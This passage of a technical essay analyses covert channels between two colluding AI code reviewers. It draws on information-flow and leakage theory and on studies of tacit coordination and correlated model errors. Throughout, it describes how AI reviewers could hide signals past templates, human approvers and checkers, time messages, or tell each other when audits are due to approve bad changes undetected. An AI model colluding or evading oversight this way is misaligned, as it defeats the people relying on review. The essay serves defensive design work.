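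The more serious gap for AI agents is that delimited release takes the secret inputs as given. The employees' salaries existed before the payroll program ran, but A writes its own verdict. If A bases the verdict on something only it has seen, instead of on the software change, it swaps the content before a permitted release, as the extra line in the payroll program did. But if the language model is outside the program that the definition covers, A's verdict is an input, and the coordinator satisfies delimited release by passing it on.

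### Keeping attackers away from the release

In 2001, Zdancewic and Myers introduced *robust declassification*, under which an attacker may affect neither what a system releases nor whether it releases anything. An active attacker, who changes data or code, then learns no more than a passive one, who only watches. Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, give a one-line example of a violation:

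*p* := *u* × *s*

Here *s* is secret, and the attacker can read *p* and change *u*, which starts at 0. A passive attacker sees *p* = 0 and learns nothing, but an active attacker can set *u* to 1 and read the secret.

Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, define the property for programs with gaps that the attacker can fill with its own code. Write *c*[*a*] for the program *c* with attack *a* in the gaps. Then, leaving aside runs that never finish, *c* is robust if the following holds for any memories *M*₁ and *M*₂ and any attacks *a* and *a*′:

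if *c*[*a*] looks the same to the attacker from *M*₁ and *M*₂, then so does *c*[*a*′]

In other words, if an attacker can't tell two secrets apart with one attack, they can't do it with any other. To enforce this, Myers and colleagues label data by integrity as well as confidentiality. A program may release only trusted data, and only if untrusted data didn't influence whether the program reached the point of release.

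Robust declassification prevents some laundering that a rule that only restricts routes would allow. For example, an attacker can feed some other secret into a password checker as though it were a password, and learn from the answer whether it equals a guess. Myers and colleagues note that a typical definition of intransitive noninterference accepts this, because the information leaves by the permitted route. But robust declassification does not limit what is released. If the coordinator sent B the company's passwords after every review, and no attacker could influence the release, it would still be robust.

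Systems that take input from outsiders usually need *endorsement*, a deliberate decision to treat data from a less trusted source as trusted. Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017), in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, show how careless endorsement can undermine a robust release. In their example, Alice and Bob send sealed bids to an auctioneer. Bob can't open Alice's bid, but he can submit "Alice's bid plus one" without knowing the amount. The auctioneer endorses both bids and then opens them, and Bob wins by the smallest possible margin. The earlier rules permit this because both bids count as trusted by the time the auctioneer opens them.

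The remedy is *transparent endorsement*, which lets a system endorse data only if whoever supplied the data could also read it. *Nonmalleable information flow* combines this with robust declassification. Reviewer B could cheat as Bob does if the coordinator accepts a file name in place of a typed verdict. B can name the file that holds reviewer A's verdict without ever reading it. B's verdict then always matches A's, so the second review adds no information.

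Cecchetti and colleagues trace the leak in Wittbold and Johnson's coin-tossing machine to the same mistake. To reveal to B whether A's bit matches the coin, the machine has to treat that bit as trusted, even though A may have chosen it after seeing the toss.

Kanniwadi and Myers define all of these properties in one pattern. A program has the property if, for every attacker, some attacker with fewer powers can achieve the same result, meaning that the system produces the same trusted outputs and the attacker can leak the same information. The properties differ in which powers the weaker attacker has:

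| Property | What the weaker attacker can read | What the weaker attacker can change |
|---|---|---|
| Noninterference | Nothing | Nothing |
| Robust declassification | Public data | Nothing |
| Transparent endorsement | Nothing | Untrusted data, but only to values it supplies itself |
| Nonmalleable information flow | Public data | Untrusted data, but only to values it supplies itself |

The restriction in the last two rows rules out changing data based on other data that the attacker can't see, as Bob did. Kanniwadi and Myers call this *mauling*.

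### Releasing what a suspected colluder wrote

Researchers designed these definitions for attackers who want somebody else's secrets. Two colluding reviewers, A and B, pose a different problem because A willingly tells B what it knows.

Cecchetti and colleagues define an attacker as any set of colluding parties. If A and B together are the attacker, A's report isn't secret from the attacker, because A can read it, so forwarding it to B leaks nothing. If B alone is the attacker, A's report is secret but counts as trusted, because B didn't influence it, so the coordinator may release it. In both cases, a signal from A to B isn't treated as a violation. *Decentralized Robustness*, by Chong and Myers, extends robustness from a single attacker to parties that distrust one another. This extension fits two reviewers who might attack each other better than two who might cooperate.

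The operator therefore needs to specify a less common attacker, one that writes whatever A writes and reads whatever B reads. The model of Myers and colleagues permits this because it defines separately what an attacker can read and what it can change. Kanniwadi and Myers's version for many parties excludes this attacker by assuming that attackers can read everything they can change, but their simpler version for one fixed attacker does not. For this attacker, A's report is both secret, because B can't read it, and untrusted, because A wrote it. If A puts information that only A has seen into the report, that counts as mauling.

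The coordinator may release only trusted data, so it can't forward A's verdict or its free text, however harmless the text looks. It also can't make the second round depend on a disagreement, because A can cause one by changing its verdict and so affect whether a release happens. Endorsing the report first doesn't help under nonmalleable information flow. Cecchetti and colleagues prove that in their language, data that is both secret and untrusted can never affect what the attacker sees.

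The coordinator can still send content determined by a trusted step. For example, after every first round it could run a standard set of tests on a clean copy of the software and send both reviewers the results. Nothing that A writes can change the results or stop them from arriving. But B doesn't benefit from A's reading of the code, which was the reason for a second round.

### Templates, human approval and checkers

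An operator who wants to keep that benefit has to accept a weaker guarantee. Myers and colleagues offer one called *qualified robustness*, which permits explicit endorsements. The proof treats an endorsed value as if it could be anything, so the guarantee doesn't cover what the attacker achieves by choosing that value. In their example, a shop sells two pieces of confidential information. An untrusted customer chooses which one the shop releases, and the seller doesn't mind which as long as the customer pays.

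This justification doesn't apply to the reviewers. The operator does care which value A chooses, because A could use the choice to send a message. So each way of endorsing A's report has to reduce what A can convey by choosing, as well as make the endorsement explicit.

A *trusted template* restricts A the most. The operator writes a fixed sentence, such as "There is a flaw of type ___ on line ___", and A fills in the blanks from set lists. A then has no control over wording, tone or layout, but 20 types of flaw and 500 lines still allow 10,000 combinations, or about 13 bits. If A may list five different flaws in any order, the 120 possible orders can carry almost 7 more bits, which the coordinator can remove by sorting the list. The coordinator should also send the template after every review, not only when A asks. Myers and colleagues' rules forbid an endorsement if untrusted data affects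 whether it happens, because an attacker could otherwise use it to control the release.

Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it seems. A person who reads each message before it goes to B can stop A from passing on a password or an obviously irrelevant remark but, like Simmons's warden, can miss a message hidden in A's choice between acceptable versions. Suppose a strict reviewer would reject 90% of 10,000 possible messages, and A knows which ones would pass. A can still choose among 1,000, so the capacity falls only from about 13 bits per message to about 10. Blocking a message also conveys information if B can see that it was blocked. It would be more effective for the person to write B a fresh summary, because A would then have no control over the wording, though A would still influence which facts went into it.

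A separate checker has a similar limit. Suppose A must support each flaw it reports with an input that crashes the software, and an ordinary program runs the input to confirm the crash. The checker can confirm that the flaw is real, but not why A chose to report it. If the change contains eight real flaws and A reports one, its choice can carry 3 bits, even though every report it could make is true.

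Using a language model as the checker also introduces a circularity. Under Denning's rule for combining labels, anything computed from A's report carries A's label, including the checker's opinion of it, so trusting that opinion is another endorsement that needs its own justification. If the checker runs on the same weights as the reviewers, the operator has little reason to trust it more than them. Sabelfeld and Sands suggest robust endorsement, in which untrusted data may not influence the decision to endorse. Read literally, that condition rules out any checker that bases its decision on A's report.

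These methods are still useful because they show the operator where to look. Kanniwadi and Myers prove that if a program passes their type system, an attacker who can interfere with it at any moment gains nothing over one who can act only at the endorsement and release statements. Their computer-checked proof covers a small programming language and ignores leaks through whether a program finishes, but the coordinator is an ordinary program and could be written in such a language. If B is the attacker and A's report is a secret input, B can learn about the report only through the release statements, whatever A wrote. In a coordinator that uses a template, the release statements could be a single line of code, and the operator can count the different messages that line can send.

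## How much may leak, and how much harm a small leak can do

An operator who can count the different messages the coordinator may send to B still has to decide how many to allow. That number depends on what two colluding reviewers could do with them.

### Counting the bits in a verdict

Information theory measures a message by how unexpected it is. A message that arrives with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, so a message that was certain to arrive carries nothing, and one with a 1 in 8 chance carries 3 bits. The average over all the messages that a sender might choose is the *entropy*, written *H*(*X*). If noise garbles some messages, the receiver gets less than this, because it is still partly unsure of the original message *X* after seeing the received message *Y*. The information that gets through is

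*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *Y*)

where *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the remaining uncertainty. The sender can change this amount by using some messages more often than others. The capacity is the highest value it can reach.

Without noise, the sender conveys the most information by using all *N* messages equally often, which gives log₂ *N* bits per message, as with Lampson's bill. A yes/no verdict therefore has a capacity of 1 bit. If reviewers can also answer "unsure", the capacity rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A thousand yes/no verdicts carry at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, enough for about twenty words of English at one byte per character.

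To use this full capacity, a reviewer would have to approve half of all changes regardless of their quality, which the operator would probably notice. If an honest reviewer approves 90% of changes and A has to match that rate, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits per verdict, or 469 bits per thousand verdicts.

The operator's count can also be too low. If A sometimes crashes before giving a verdict and B can tell, silence is a third message. If the coordinator forwards each verdict as soon as it arrives, and B can distinguish 60 arrival times, there are 120 combinations of verdict and time, which can carry 6.9 bits. The verdict accounts for one of those bits. The coordinator can remove the extra capacity by sending something at a fixed time after every review.

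In *Covert Channels*, Moskowitz and Kang (1994) measure a timing channel's capacity as the highest ratio of information per message to average time per message that the sender can achieve. Suppose A can make its tests last one minute or two, and B can tell which. If A uses both equally often, it sends 1 bit every 1.5 minutes on average, or 0.667 bits per minute. Choosing the short run 62% of the time gives the maximum, 0.694 bits per minute.

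Millen (1987) showed that an information flow violates Goguen and Meseguer's definition of noninterference exactly when the corresponding channel has a capacity above zero. Capacity can therefore measure how far a system falls short of noninterference.

### The Orange Book's limits

The Orange Book, a standard for evaluating secure computers that the US Department of Defense adopted in 1985, includes numerical limits for covert channels. Its section *A Guideline on Covert Channels* classifies a channel that carries more than 100 bits per second as high-capacity, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It treats channels below 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings. It also recommends that, where possible, the system be able to log the use of any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds.

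Slow channels were accepted because removing them could hurt performance. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, gives figures for several channels and remedies. One channel is the shared counter that many operating systems use to assign process IDs, which in most systems can carry 10 to 500 bits per second. Assigning the IDs at random can cut that to almost nothing, with a negligible effect on performance.

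Other remedies have larger drawbacks or achieve less. Blurring the clocks that programs can read slowed one system by 5–6%. Running dummy processes to create noise can remove up to about 75% of a typical channel's capacity, but it also slows the system, and the sender can still send the same message by taking four times as long. Logging may deter people from using a channel, but Gligor notes that logs generally cannot show what leaked, because the sender can encrypt it first.

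Moskowitz and Kang calculated how one such remedy affects legitimate users. In their example, a database accepts an update only if everyone with a copy votes for it, and one voter wants to signal to the user who requested the update. A vote against always blocks the update, but a vote in favour has no visible effect if somebody else votes against. The system can therefore hide the signal by adding random votes against. With 13 other voters and no random objections, the channel carries 1 bit per update. If each voter objects at random 10% of the time, the standard formula for this kind of channel gives a capacity of 0.15 bits, but an honest user needs about 5 tries on average to get an update accepted. At 30%, the capacity falls to 0.005 bits and the average rises to about 211 tries. A coordinator that hid A's objections among random rejections would likewise reject good changes.

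The Orange Book's limits would do little to restrain the two reviewers. A channel at 1 bit per second can carry a 128-bit encryption key in just over two minutes. A reviewer that gives 1,000 verdicts a day sends about 0.012 bits per second, which is below the rate at which the book recommends logging. The limits are better suited to stopping an attacker who wants to copy large files than one who needs to send a single number.

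### Short messages and zero capacity

Moskowitz and Kang object to relying on capacity alone, because it is a long-run average. They describe a channel that sends its first bit in 1 unit of time, its second in 2, its third in 4, doubling each time. Sending *n* bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 units, so the average rate is *n* / (2ⁿ − 1), which approaches zero as *n* grows. The channel therefore has zero capacity per unit of time, yet it delivers its first 4 bits without error in 15 units. Their other example, which also has zero capacity, is a channel that carries 100 bits in the first unit of time and only noise afterwards.

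Noninterference rules out both channels, because in each one A affects what B sees in the first unit of time. The problem arises only when an operator gives up noninterference and relies on a low leakage rate instead.

Moskowitz and Kang proposed a *small message criterion* to use alongside capacity. The designer decides which combinations of message length, transmission time and accuracy are tolerable. For example, an operator might require that no 10-bit message can get from A to B within a day with more than 60% accuracy. They left working out such trade-offs for real systems to later research.

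The covert-channel survey *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement* distinguishes systems that a small, fixed leak can compromise from those that only a fast, continuous leak can. Two colluding reviewers may need only a small leak. Ten yes/no verdicts can carry ten bits, enough for A to point B to one of 1,024 software changes. If both already know which change is in question, one verdict can signal the decision to let it through.

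### What one bit is worth

A leak's size in bits does not determine its value to the receiver. Suppose B has one chance to guess a secret. *Min-entropy leakage* compares B's chance of guessing correctly before and after it sees a message:

leakage = log₂ (chance after / chance before)

Suppose A leaks one bit of a secret to B. If the secret is a random 128-bit key, B's chance of guessing it rises from 2⁻¹²⁸ to 2⁻¹²⁷, which is still negligible. If the secret is the answer to a yes/no question, with both answers equally likely, the same one-bit leak raises B's chance from 1/2 to 1.

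Researchers who use this measure prefer it to ordinary entropy because a secret can have high entropy and still be easy to guess. Suppose half of all users choose the password "password" and the other half choose a random 128-bit string. The entropy is about 65 bits, but an attacker who guesses "password" first will be right half the time.

Guessing a whole secret in one try isn't the only thing an adversary might want. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, introduced *g-leakage* to cover other goals, such as guessing part of a secret or getting close to it. A *gain function* *g*(*w*, *x*) gives the adversary's payoff from guess or action *w* when the secret is *x*. If the secret has probability π(*x*), the best expected gain without a message is

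*V* = max over *w* of Σₓ π(*x*) *g*(*w*, *x*)

After a message arrives, the adversary updates the probabilities and picks the best *w* again. The g-leakage is the logarithm of the ratio of the average gain with the message to the gain without it.

Alvim and colleagues proved that a channel with a *min-capacity* of *C* bits can multiply the adversary's expected gain by at most 2 to the power *C*. Min-capacity is the highest min-entropy leakage the channel can produce for any initial probabilities of the secret. For a channel without noise, it equals log₂ *N*, where *N* is the number of possible outputs, the same as ordinary capacity. The theorem holds for every secret and every gain function that is never negative.

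Seeing A's one-bit verdict can at most double B's gain. Without seeing it, B can toss a coin and act as though the result were the verdict. The coin will match the verdict half the time, and in those cases B does as well as if it had seen the verdict. Its gains in the other cases can't be negative, so guessing gives B at least half of what seeing the verdict would. By the same argument, seeing one of *N* possible messages can multiply B's gain by at most *N*.

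The theorem limits only the ratio, which can be misleading. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a database with random 10-bit passwords for 1,000 users. A program reveals one user's password. For an attacker who wants the whole database, the chance of success rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰, while for an attacker who wants any one password, it rises from 2⁻¹⁰, about 1 in 1,000, to certainty. Both chances rise by a factor of 2¹⁰, so the leakage is 10 bits in each case.

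They therefore also study *additive leakage*, the difference between the two gains. Suppose the payoff of each action B might take varies by at most 1 depending on the secret. A channel that perfectly conveys one of *N* values can then add at most 1 − 1/*N* to B's expected gain. They prove that adding a step before or after a channel cannot raise this limit, so it applies to every channel with *N* messages.

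B could gain at most 0.5 from a yes/no verdict and 0.9999 from the coordinator's template, which has 10,000 possible messages. Replacing the template with a yes/no verdict cuts the capacity from about 13 bits to 1 but only halves B's maximum gain. The replacement makes a bigger difference if B needs many bits to do anything useful.

The coordinator could try to reduce the leak below one bit by adding noise. It would use A's real verdict for its own decision but sometimes flip the copy it sends to B. The table gives the results when A uses its verdict to send B the answer to a yes/no question, with both answers equally likely.

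| Share of verdicts flipped | Capacity (bits) | Min-capacity (bits) | Chance that B gets the fact right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 1% | 0.92 | 0.99 | 99% |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.85 | 90% |
| 25% | 0.19 | 0.58 | 75% |
| 40% | 0.03 | 0.26 | 60% |

Flipping a quarter of the verdicts removes 81% of the capacity, but B is still right three times out of four. Min-capacity falls more slowly and better reflects the risk. Noise also gives little protection when A repeats a message. Even with 40% of verdicts flipped, B will almost certainly be right if A sends the same fact 1,000 times and B goes with the majority.

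### A sender that picks the most damaging fact

The yes/no example assumes that the one bit that leaks is the one that matters. Schroeder de Witt argues that we should expect this from capable AI agents. The argument starts from Lampson's bill, which may leak a few bits of a customer's record to the service's owner. An ordinary program has no reason to leak one part of the record rather than another. But if the service and the owner can both reason and share enough background knowledge, they can recognize the same fact as the most damaging one, such as whether the customer has a particular diagnosis or is likely to default on a loan. They don't have to use the bill to agree on which fact to send, so they can use its whole capacity for the answer.

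Schroeder de Witt calls this the *strategic confinement problem*. Limits on how much information a channel can carry still hold, but a small leak no longer implies a small harm. In this account, a designer who wants to draw that conclusion has to establish at least one of three conditions:

- The sender is not strategic, meaning that it does not choose what to leak according to the harm it would do.
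- The sender and receiver do not share enough knowledge to single out the same harmful fact.
- The channel's remaining capacity is lower than the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them.

It would be hard to show that reviewer A isn't strategic, because nobody has a complete specification of how a language model behaves. Relying on A and B to lack shared knowledge is an even less promising defence, because they run on the same weights.

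Limiting a channel's capacity can prevent harm that requires leaking a lot of data. Suppose A wants to leak the company's 10-megabyte codebase, which is 80 million bits uncompressed. A thousand yes/no verdicts can carry only one part in 80,000 of that. Preventing the leak of a single yes/no fact is much harder, because the capacity must be below the fact's entropy. That entropy is at most 1 bit, and it is only 0.08 bits for a fact that is true in 1% of cases.

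Schroeder de Witt's capacity condition, that the channel's capacity be lower than the entropy of the harmful fact, is also too weak. An evenly balanced yes/no fact has an entropy of 1 bit. A verdict that arrives flipped 1% of the time has a capacity of 0.92 bits, so it meets the condition, yet B learns the fact with 99% accuracy. The condition only prevents B from learning the fact with almost no errors, which B may not need. Designers should instead use the stricter standard that Schroeder de Witt uses elsewhere in the note, that the channel should carry almost no information about the harmful fact.

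Showing that the sender is not strategic makes a harmful leak less likely but doesn't rule it out. Suppose a record contains 1,000 independent yes/no facts, only one of which is damaging. A faulty program that leaks one fact at random has a 0.1% chance of leaking the damaging one. A strategic sender picks that one every time, so the expected harm is 1,000 times greater, even though both channels have the same capacity and the same worst case.

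### How much this adds to g-leakage

Schroeder de Witt presents the argument as a new interpretation of confinement, not a new theory of communication, and acknowledges that researchers had already measured leaks by their value to an adversary and studied attackers who adapt their strategy. The difference, according to the note, is that existing frameworks take the adversary's goals as given, whereas colluding agents can choose whichever fact would do the most harm.

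This is true of g-leakage with one fixed gain function, but not of the limits that hold for all gain functions. The min-capacity theorem covers every goal the receiver might have. It also covers every rule that A might use to turn what it knows into a verdict, because any such rule still produces only two possible messages. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) defines a measure called *maximal g-leakage*, which takes the worst case over every function of the secret that the adversary might want to guess.

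Shared background knowledge doesn't get around these limits either. Someone who knows a connection between two apparently unrelated facts can learn one from the other. Alvim and colleagues prove that a channel's capacity, in both the ratio and the difference versions, limits what anyone can learn this way, whatever the connection. So even if A and B have an unspoken code because they share the same weights, one verdict can't more than double B's chance of guessing a secret.

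The strategic argument therefore adds little mathematically, but it is a reason to take the worst case seriously and not to treat low capacity as proof of safety. The worst case is a better guide than the average for an agent that chooses what to send, though a designer might reasonably ignore it for an ordinary program that leaks by accident.

The ratio theorem excludes negative gains, and this gap matters for collusion because colluding reviewers may have a lot to lose if they get caught. Suppose a human auditor checks half of all changes and catches every bad one among them, and that A can see which changes are due for an audit but B can't. The pair gains 1 if a bad change is accepted and loses 3 if it is caught. Without a signal, approving a bad change has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1, so B is better off rejecting it and getting 0. If A sends B one bit indicating whether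 an audit is due, B can approve bad changes only when no audit is due, for an expected gain of 0.5. The audits then no longer deter the pair from colluding, and no finite factor describes the rise from 0 to 0.5.

Additive leakage gives a valid bound on B's gain in this case. B's payoff from approving ranges from −3 to 1, a spread of 4, so one bit can add at most 4 × 0.5 = 2 to its expected gain. The actual increase is 0.5. The operator can also remove the problem without changing the channel. If the operator chooses which changes to audit only after both final verdicts are in, A has nothing useful to tell B about the audit.

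Schroeder de Witt recommends measures of this general kind, which control what agents jointly know as well as who may talk to whom, but says it is far from clear what tools could do this. Timing the audits is a simple tool, but it works only for information that the operator creates and can withhold. It can't stop A from telling B about a weakness that A found in the code.

### Closing channels and limiting damage

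Schroeder de Witt also argues that Lampson's other remedy, removing channels altogether, is impractical for capable agents, partly because nobody can fully specify how they behave. That overstates the problem for channels like the shared ticket counter, because noninterference can be proved without specifying the agent's behaviour. The argument is much stronger for permitted channels such as A's verdict, where the operator wants B's behaviour to depend on what A sends.

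Schroeder de Witt expects advances in model capability to help the agents more than the monitors. More capable monitors mostly get better at reading messages and reducing the channel's capacity, while more capable agents get better at disguising messages and choosing what to send. If the agents can verify each other's identity, an overseer cannot test them by posing as one of them. The prediction is plausible, but the note includes no measurement of which side gains more.

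The note's main recommendation is to design systems so that any remaining communication cannot cause unacceptable harm. For the two reviewers, this means limiting what their joint approval can do. The company might release each accepted change to a small group of users first and reverse it automatically if something goes wrong.

The additive limit shows why this can work better than reducing capacity. Suppose these precautions keep the loss from any one bad change below $10,000, and the colluders' gain equals the company's loss. One bit from A can then add at most $5,000 to the expected loss per change, however A chooses it. Two bits can add at most $7,500, and no number of bits can add more than $10,000. Halving the maximum loss to $5,000 would halve all of these limits. The operator also needs a limit on total losses, because 1,000 bad changes at up to $10,000 each could cost up to $10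 million.

To set such limits, the operator has to know the worst thing a joint approval could cause, which may be as hard as listing every covert channel. A flaw in accepted code might do no visible harm during the trial period but a great deal later. Schroeder de Witt says that a security argument should consider which coordinated actions remain possible and how bad they could be, but gives no procedure for finding out. Tight limits also make the reviewers less useful, since the company wants their approval so that it can release changes quickly.

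Even so, a limit on damage, unlike a limit on capacity, can also reduce harm that requires no communication. Additive leakage measures only the extra harm that a message makes possible. If A and B would approve the same bad change without exchanging any information, closing every channel between them would not prevent it, but a cap on what their approval can do would still limit the loss.

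## Coordination that needs no message

Suppose reviewers A and B run on separate machines with no shared counter, file or clock, and the coordinator forwards nothing. Both receive the same software change, which contains a flaw that their model doesn't detect, and both approve it. Purging either reviewer's commands would change nothing that the other sees, so noninterference holds in both directions.

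The verdicts match because they have a common cause. Both reviewers apply the same weights, *W*, to the same change, *X*. If *a* and *b* are their verdicts, then

P(*a*, *b* | *W*, *X*) = P(*a* | *W*, *X*) × P(*b* | *W*, *X*)

So for someone who knows exactly how the model treats this change, A's verdict gives no further information about B's. The two verdicts can still always agree. If the model always approves *X*, both factors on the right are 1, and so is their product.

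Two reviewers can miss the same flaws even when their runs share no random numbers. Suppose 10% of serious flaws fall into a blind spot, where any single run misses a flaw 91% of the time, and a run misses other serious flaws 1% of the time. Each reviewer then misses 0.1 × 0.91 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 10% of serious flaws. Both miss 0.1 × 0.91² + 0.9 × 0.01² = 8.3%, compared with 1% if their misses were independent.

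### Matching on purpose

A blind spot involves no intention to match, but agents can also try to match without contact. The economist Thomas Schelling explained how people do this with *focal points*, options that stand out to everyone involved. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two players who each choose a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if they match. Random choices would match 1% of the time, but people often choose 1, 50 or 100.

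In the formal version, each player has a *salience function* that scores how much each outcome stands out, and the focal point is the outcome with the highest score. Players with different functions may not share a focal point. Two copies of a model that read the same text should have almost the same function, so they should be more likely to share one than two human strangers.

In a *correlated equilibrium*, a concept Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, each player receives a recommended action based on a signal, and neither can gain by ignoring their recommendation if the other follows theirs. Suppose two players must choose option 1 or option 2 and get nothing unless they match. If both choose 1, the first player gets 3 and the second gets 2. If both choose 2, the payoffs are reversed. In one equilibrium without a signal, each player chooses their preferred option 60% of the time and gets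 1.2 on average. If both see the same coin toss and choose 1 on heads and 2 on tails, each gets 2.5 on average.

The coin carries no information from one player to the other. For the reviewers, anything that both receive could serve as the coin, including the software change itself. Noninterference permits this because the change comes from the coordinator and would be the same whatever A did. Suppose two colluding reviewers each approve only half of the flawed changes, because approving all of them would look suspicious. If they choose independently, both approve 25% of the flawed changes, but if they apply the same rule to features of the change, both approve 50%.

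Two copies of a model might arrive at that rule separately, whereas two people would have to agree on it in advance. Schroeder de Witt notes that shared salience of this kind uses none of a channel's capacity, so no limit on the bits A can send to B would prevent it.

### Games played without contact

Aharon and colleagues tested more than 20 language models on multiple-choice questions from an earlier experiment with about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. In the "pick" version of a question, the player just chooses an option, while in the "coordinate" version, the player scores only if a partner chooses the same one. They asked the models each question 90 times, with the options in three different orders.

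Their results give the chance that two randomly chosen answers match, multiplied by the number of options. The Nottingham questions that they quote have five options each, which makes the chance rate 20% and gives these average match rates:

| Players | Asked only to pick | Asked to match a partner |
|---|---|---|
| People | 24% | 44% |
| Llama models | 44% | 50% |
| Qwen models | 40% | 43% |

Asking people to match raised their matching rate by 20 percentage points, but asking models raised theirs by only 3 to 6. Most of the models' matching was therefore already present when they had no reason to match. The Amsterdam questions show the same pattern. Each row for models pools several versions from one family, so exact copies might match more often.

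One question offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. When the prompt recommended choosing the option most unlike the others, the models almost always picked Ontario, the only one outside the United States. Their answers matched 99% of the time in the "pick" version but only 57% when they were asked to coordinate. An ordinary instruction given to both reviewers, such as "start with the most unusual file", could have a similar effect.

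More reasoning did not help the models match. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-oss-120B often ended long chains of reasoning by choosing the first option listed. This rule works poorly when the order changes between runs, but two reviewers who read the same files in the same order would match by following it.

Comparing picking with coordinating is also a practical way to tell correlated error from intended coordination. An operator could plant flaws and tell only some reviewers, chosen at random, that a copy will review the same change. If joint misses rise among those reviewers, a shared blind spot alone can't explain the increase. But it could still be innocent if each reviewer relies on the other to catch mistakes.

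*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test closer to collusion. Copies of each of 13 models played one-round, two-player games without messages or shared memory, and each copy was told that the other player was the same model. A score of 0 meant the result of a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, and 1 meant the best possible joint result. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of seven types of game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four.

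The other 11 models were small open-weight ones. When the players had to choose *different* actions, several of these models scored below −0.5, where −1 is the worst possible score, because both copies tended to make the same choice. The two larger models did much better. Reviewers who want to approve the same bad change only need to make the same choice. They would need to choose differently if, for example, they wanted to take turns objecting so that both looked careful.

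One of the games was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The prompt told each copy to maximize its own reward, yet most models beat the baseline. A possible reason is *superrationality*, the idea that an agent can expect an identical agent to reach the same conclusion it does. So an operator can't assume that one reviewer will expose the other just because doing so would earn it a higher reward. But Sinishaw and colleagues told every player about its partner, so their results don't show whether the models were reasoning about a copy or acting on habits that the copies share anyway.

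### When the players can see each other

Many experiments on coordination let information pass during play. In *LLM-Coordination*, Agashe, Fan and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4-turbo and three other models in four cooperative games. In one game, Overcooked, two agents share a kitchen and score points by delivering soup. GPT-4-turbo paired with itself outscored agents trained specifically for the game in three of five kitchen layouts. In a layout where neither agent could finish a soup alone, the GPT-4-turbo pair scored 180, compared with 170 for the best trained pair.

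These agents were openly trying to cooperate, so the results concern intended coordination, not shared mistakes. The results are also weak evidence about isolated instances, because one agent's moves affect what another observes. Each cook sees where the other is and what is in the pots, and players in the card game Hanabi can give each other hints.

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired 24 copies of a model at random. Each member of a pair chose one of ten letters and scored if the two letters matched. Each agent then saw its partner's choice, and it remembered its last five games. With three of the four models tested, the whole group had settled on one letter by about the fifteenth round.

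This process depends on each agent seeing what others chose, so isolation would stop it. Before their first game, copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 showed no significant preference among the ten letters, so without contact they would have matched about 10% of the time. But when agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly chose "A" in their first game, before any interaction, and isolation would not prevent these matches.

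The two reviewers could develop a convention in the same way if they kept notes between reviews and learned each other's verdicts. Starting every review with an empty context would prevent this, unless past verdicts reached them another way, such as through the code repository.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Replacing reviewer B with a different model removes part of the common cause. How much this helps depends on how much different models' errors overlap, which several groups have measured.

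*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guesses among the wrong answers. Models from the same company made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even from different companies, which suggests the overlap may grow as models improve.

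Newer models also make correlated errors. On a mixture of fairly easy questions, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found an average error correlation of 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.46 between models from different families. On a harder set, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38.

A lower correlation reduces joint misses less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the joint-miss formula for reviewers with different miss rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, and an error correlation ρ:

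*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Researchers had pairs of 15 open-weight models judge true and false claims, and read each model's judgement from its internal activity instead of its text. With one method, pairs from different families had an average correlation of 0.26, against 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for mixed pairs, at 8.9% against 9.8%. With another method, that share was slightly higher for mixed pairs, at 8.9% against 8.4%.

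A weaker model from another company can be a worse second reviewer than another copy of the first, even if its errors are less correlated with the first reviewer's. By the formula, if both reviewers miss 10% of flaws, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts the share of flaws that both miss from 4.2% to 3.3%. But if the new reviewer misses 20% of flaws, that share rises to 5.1%, even with ρ at 0.26.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on reviewing. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of software, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two separate reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a model from another company found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the other company's best model, so some of the gain may come from using a better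 reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper model from another company did no better than the original model.

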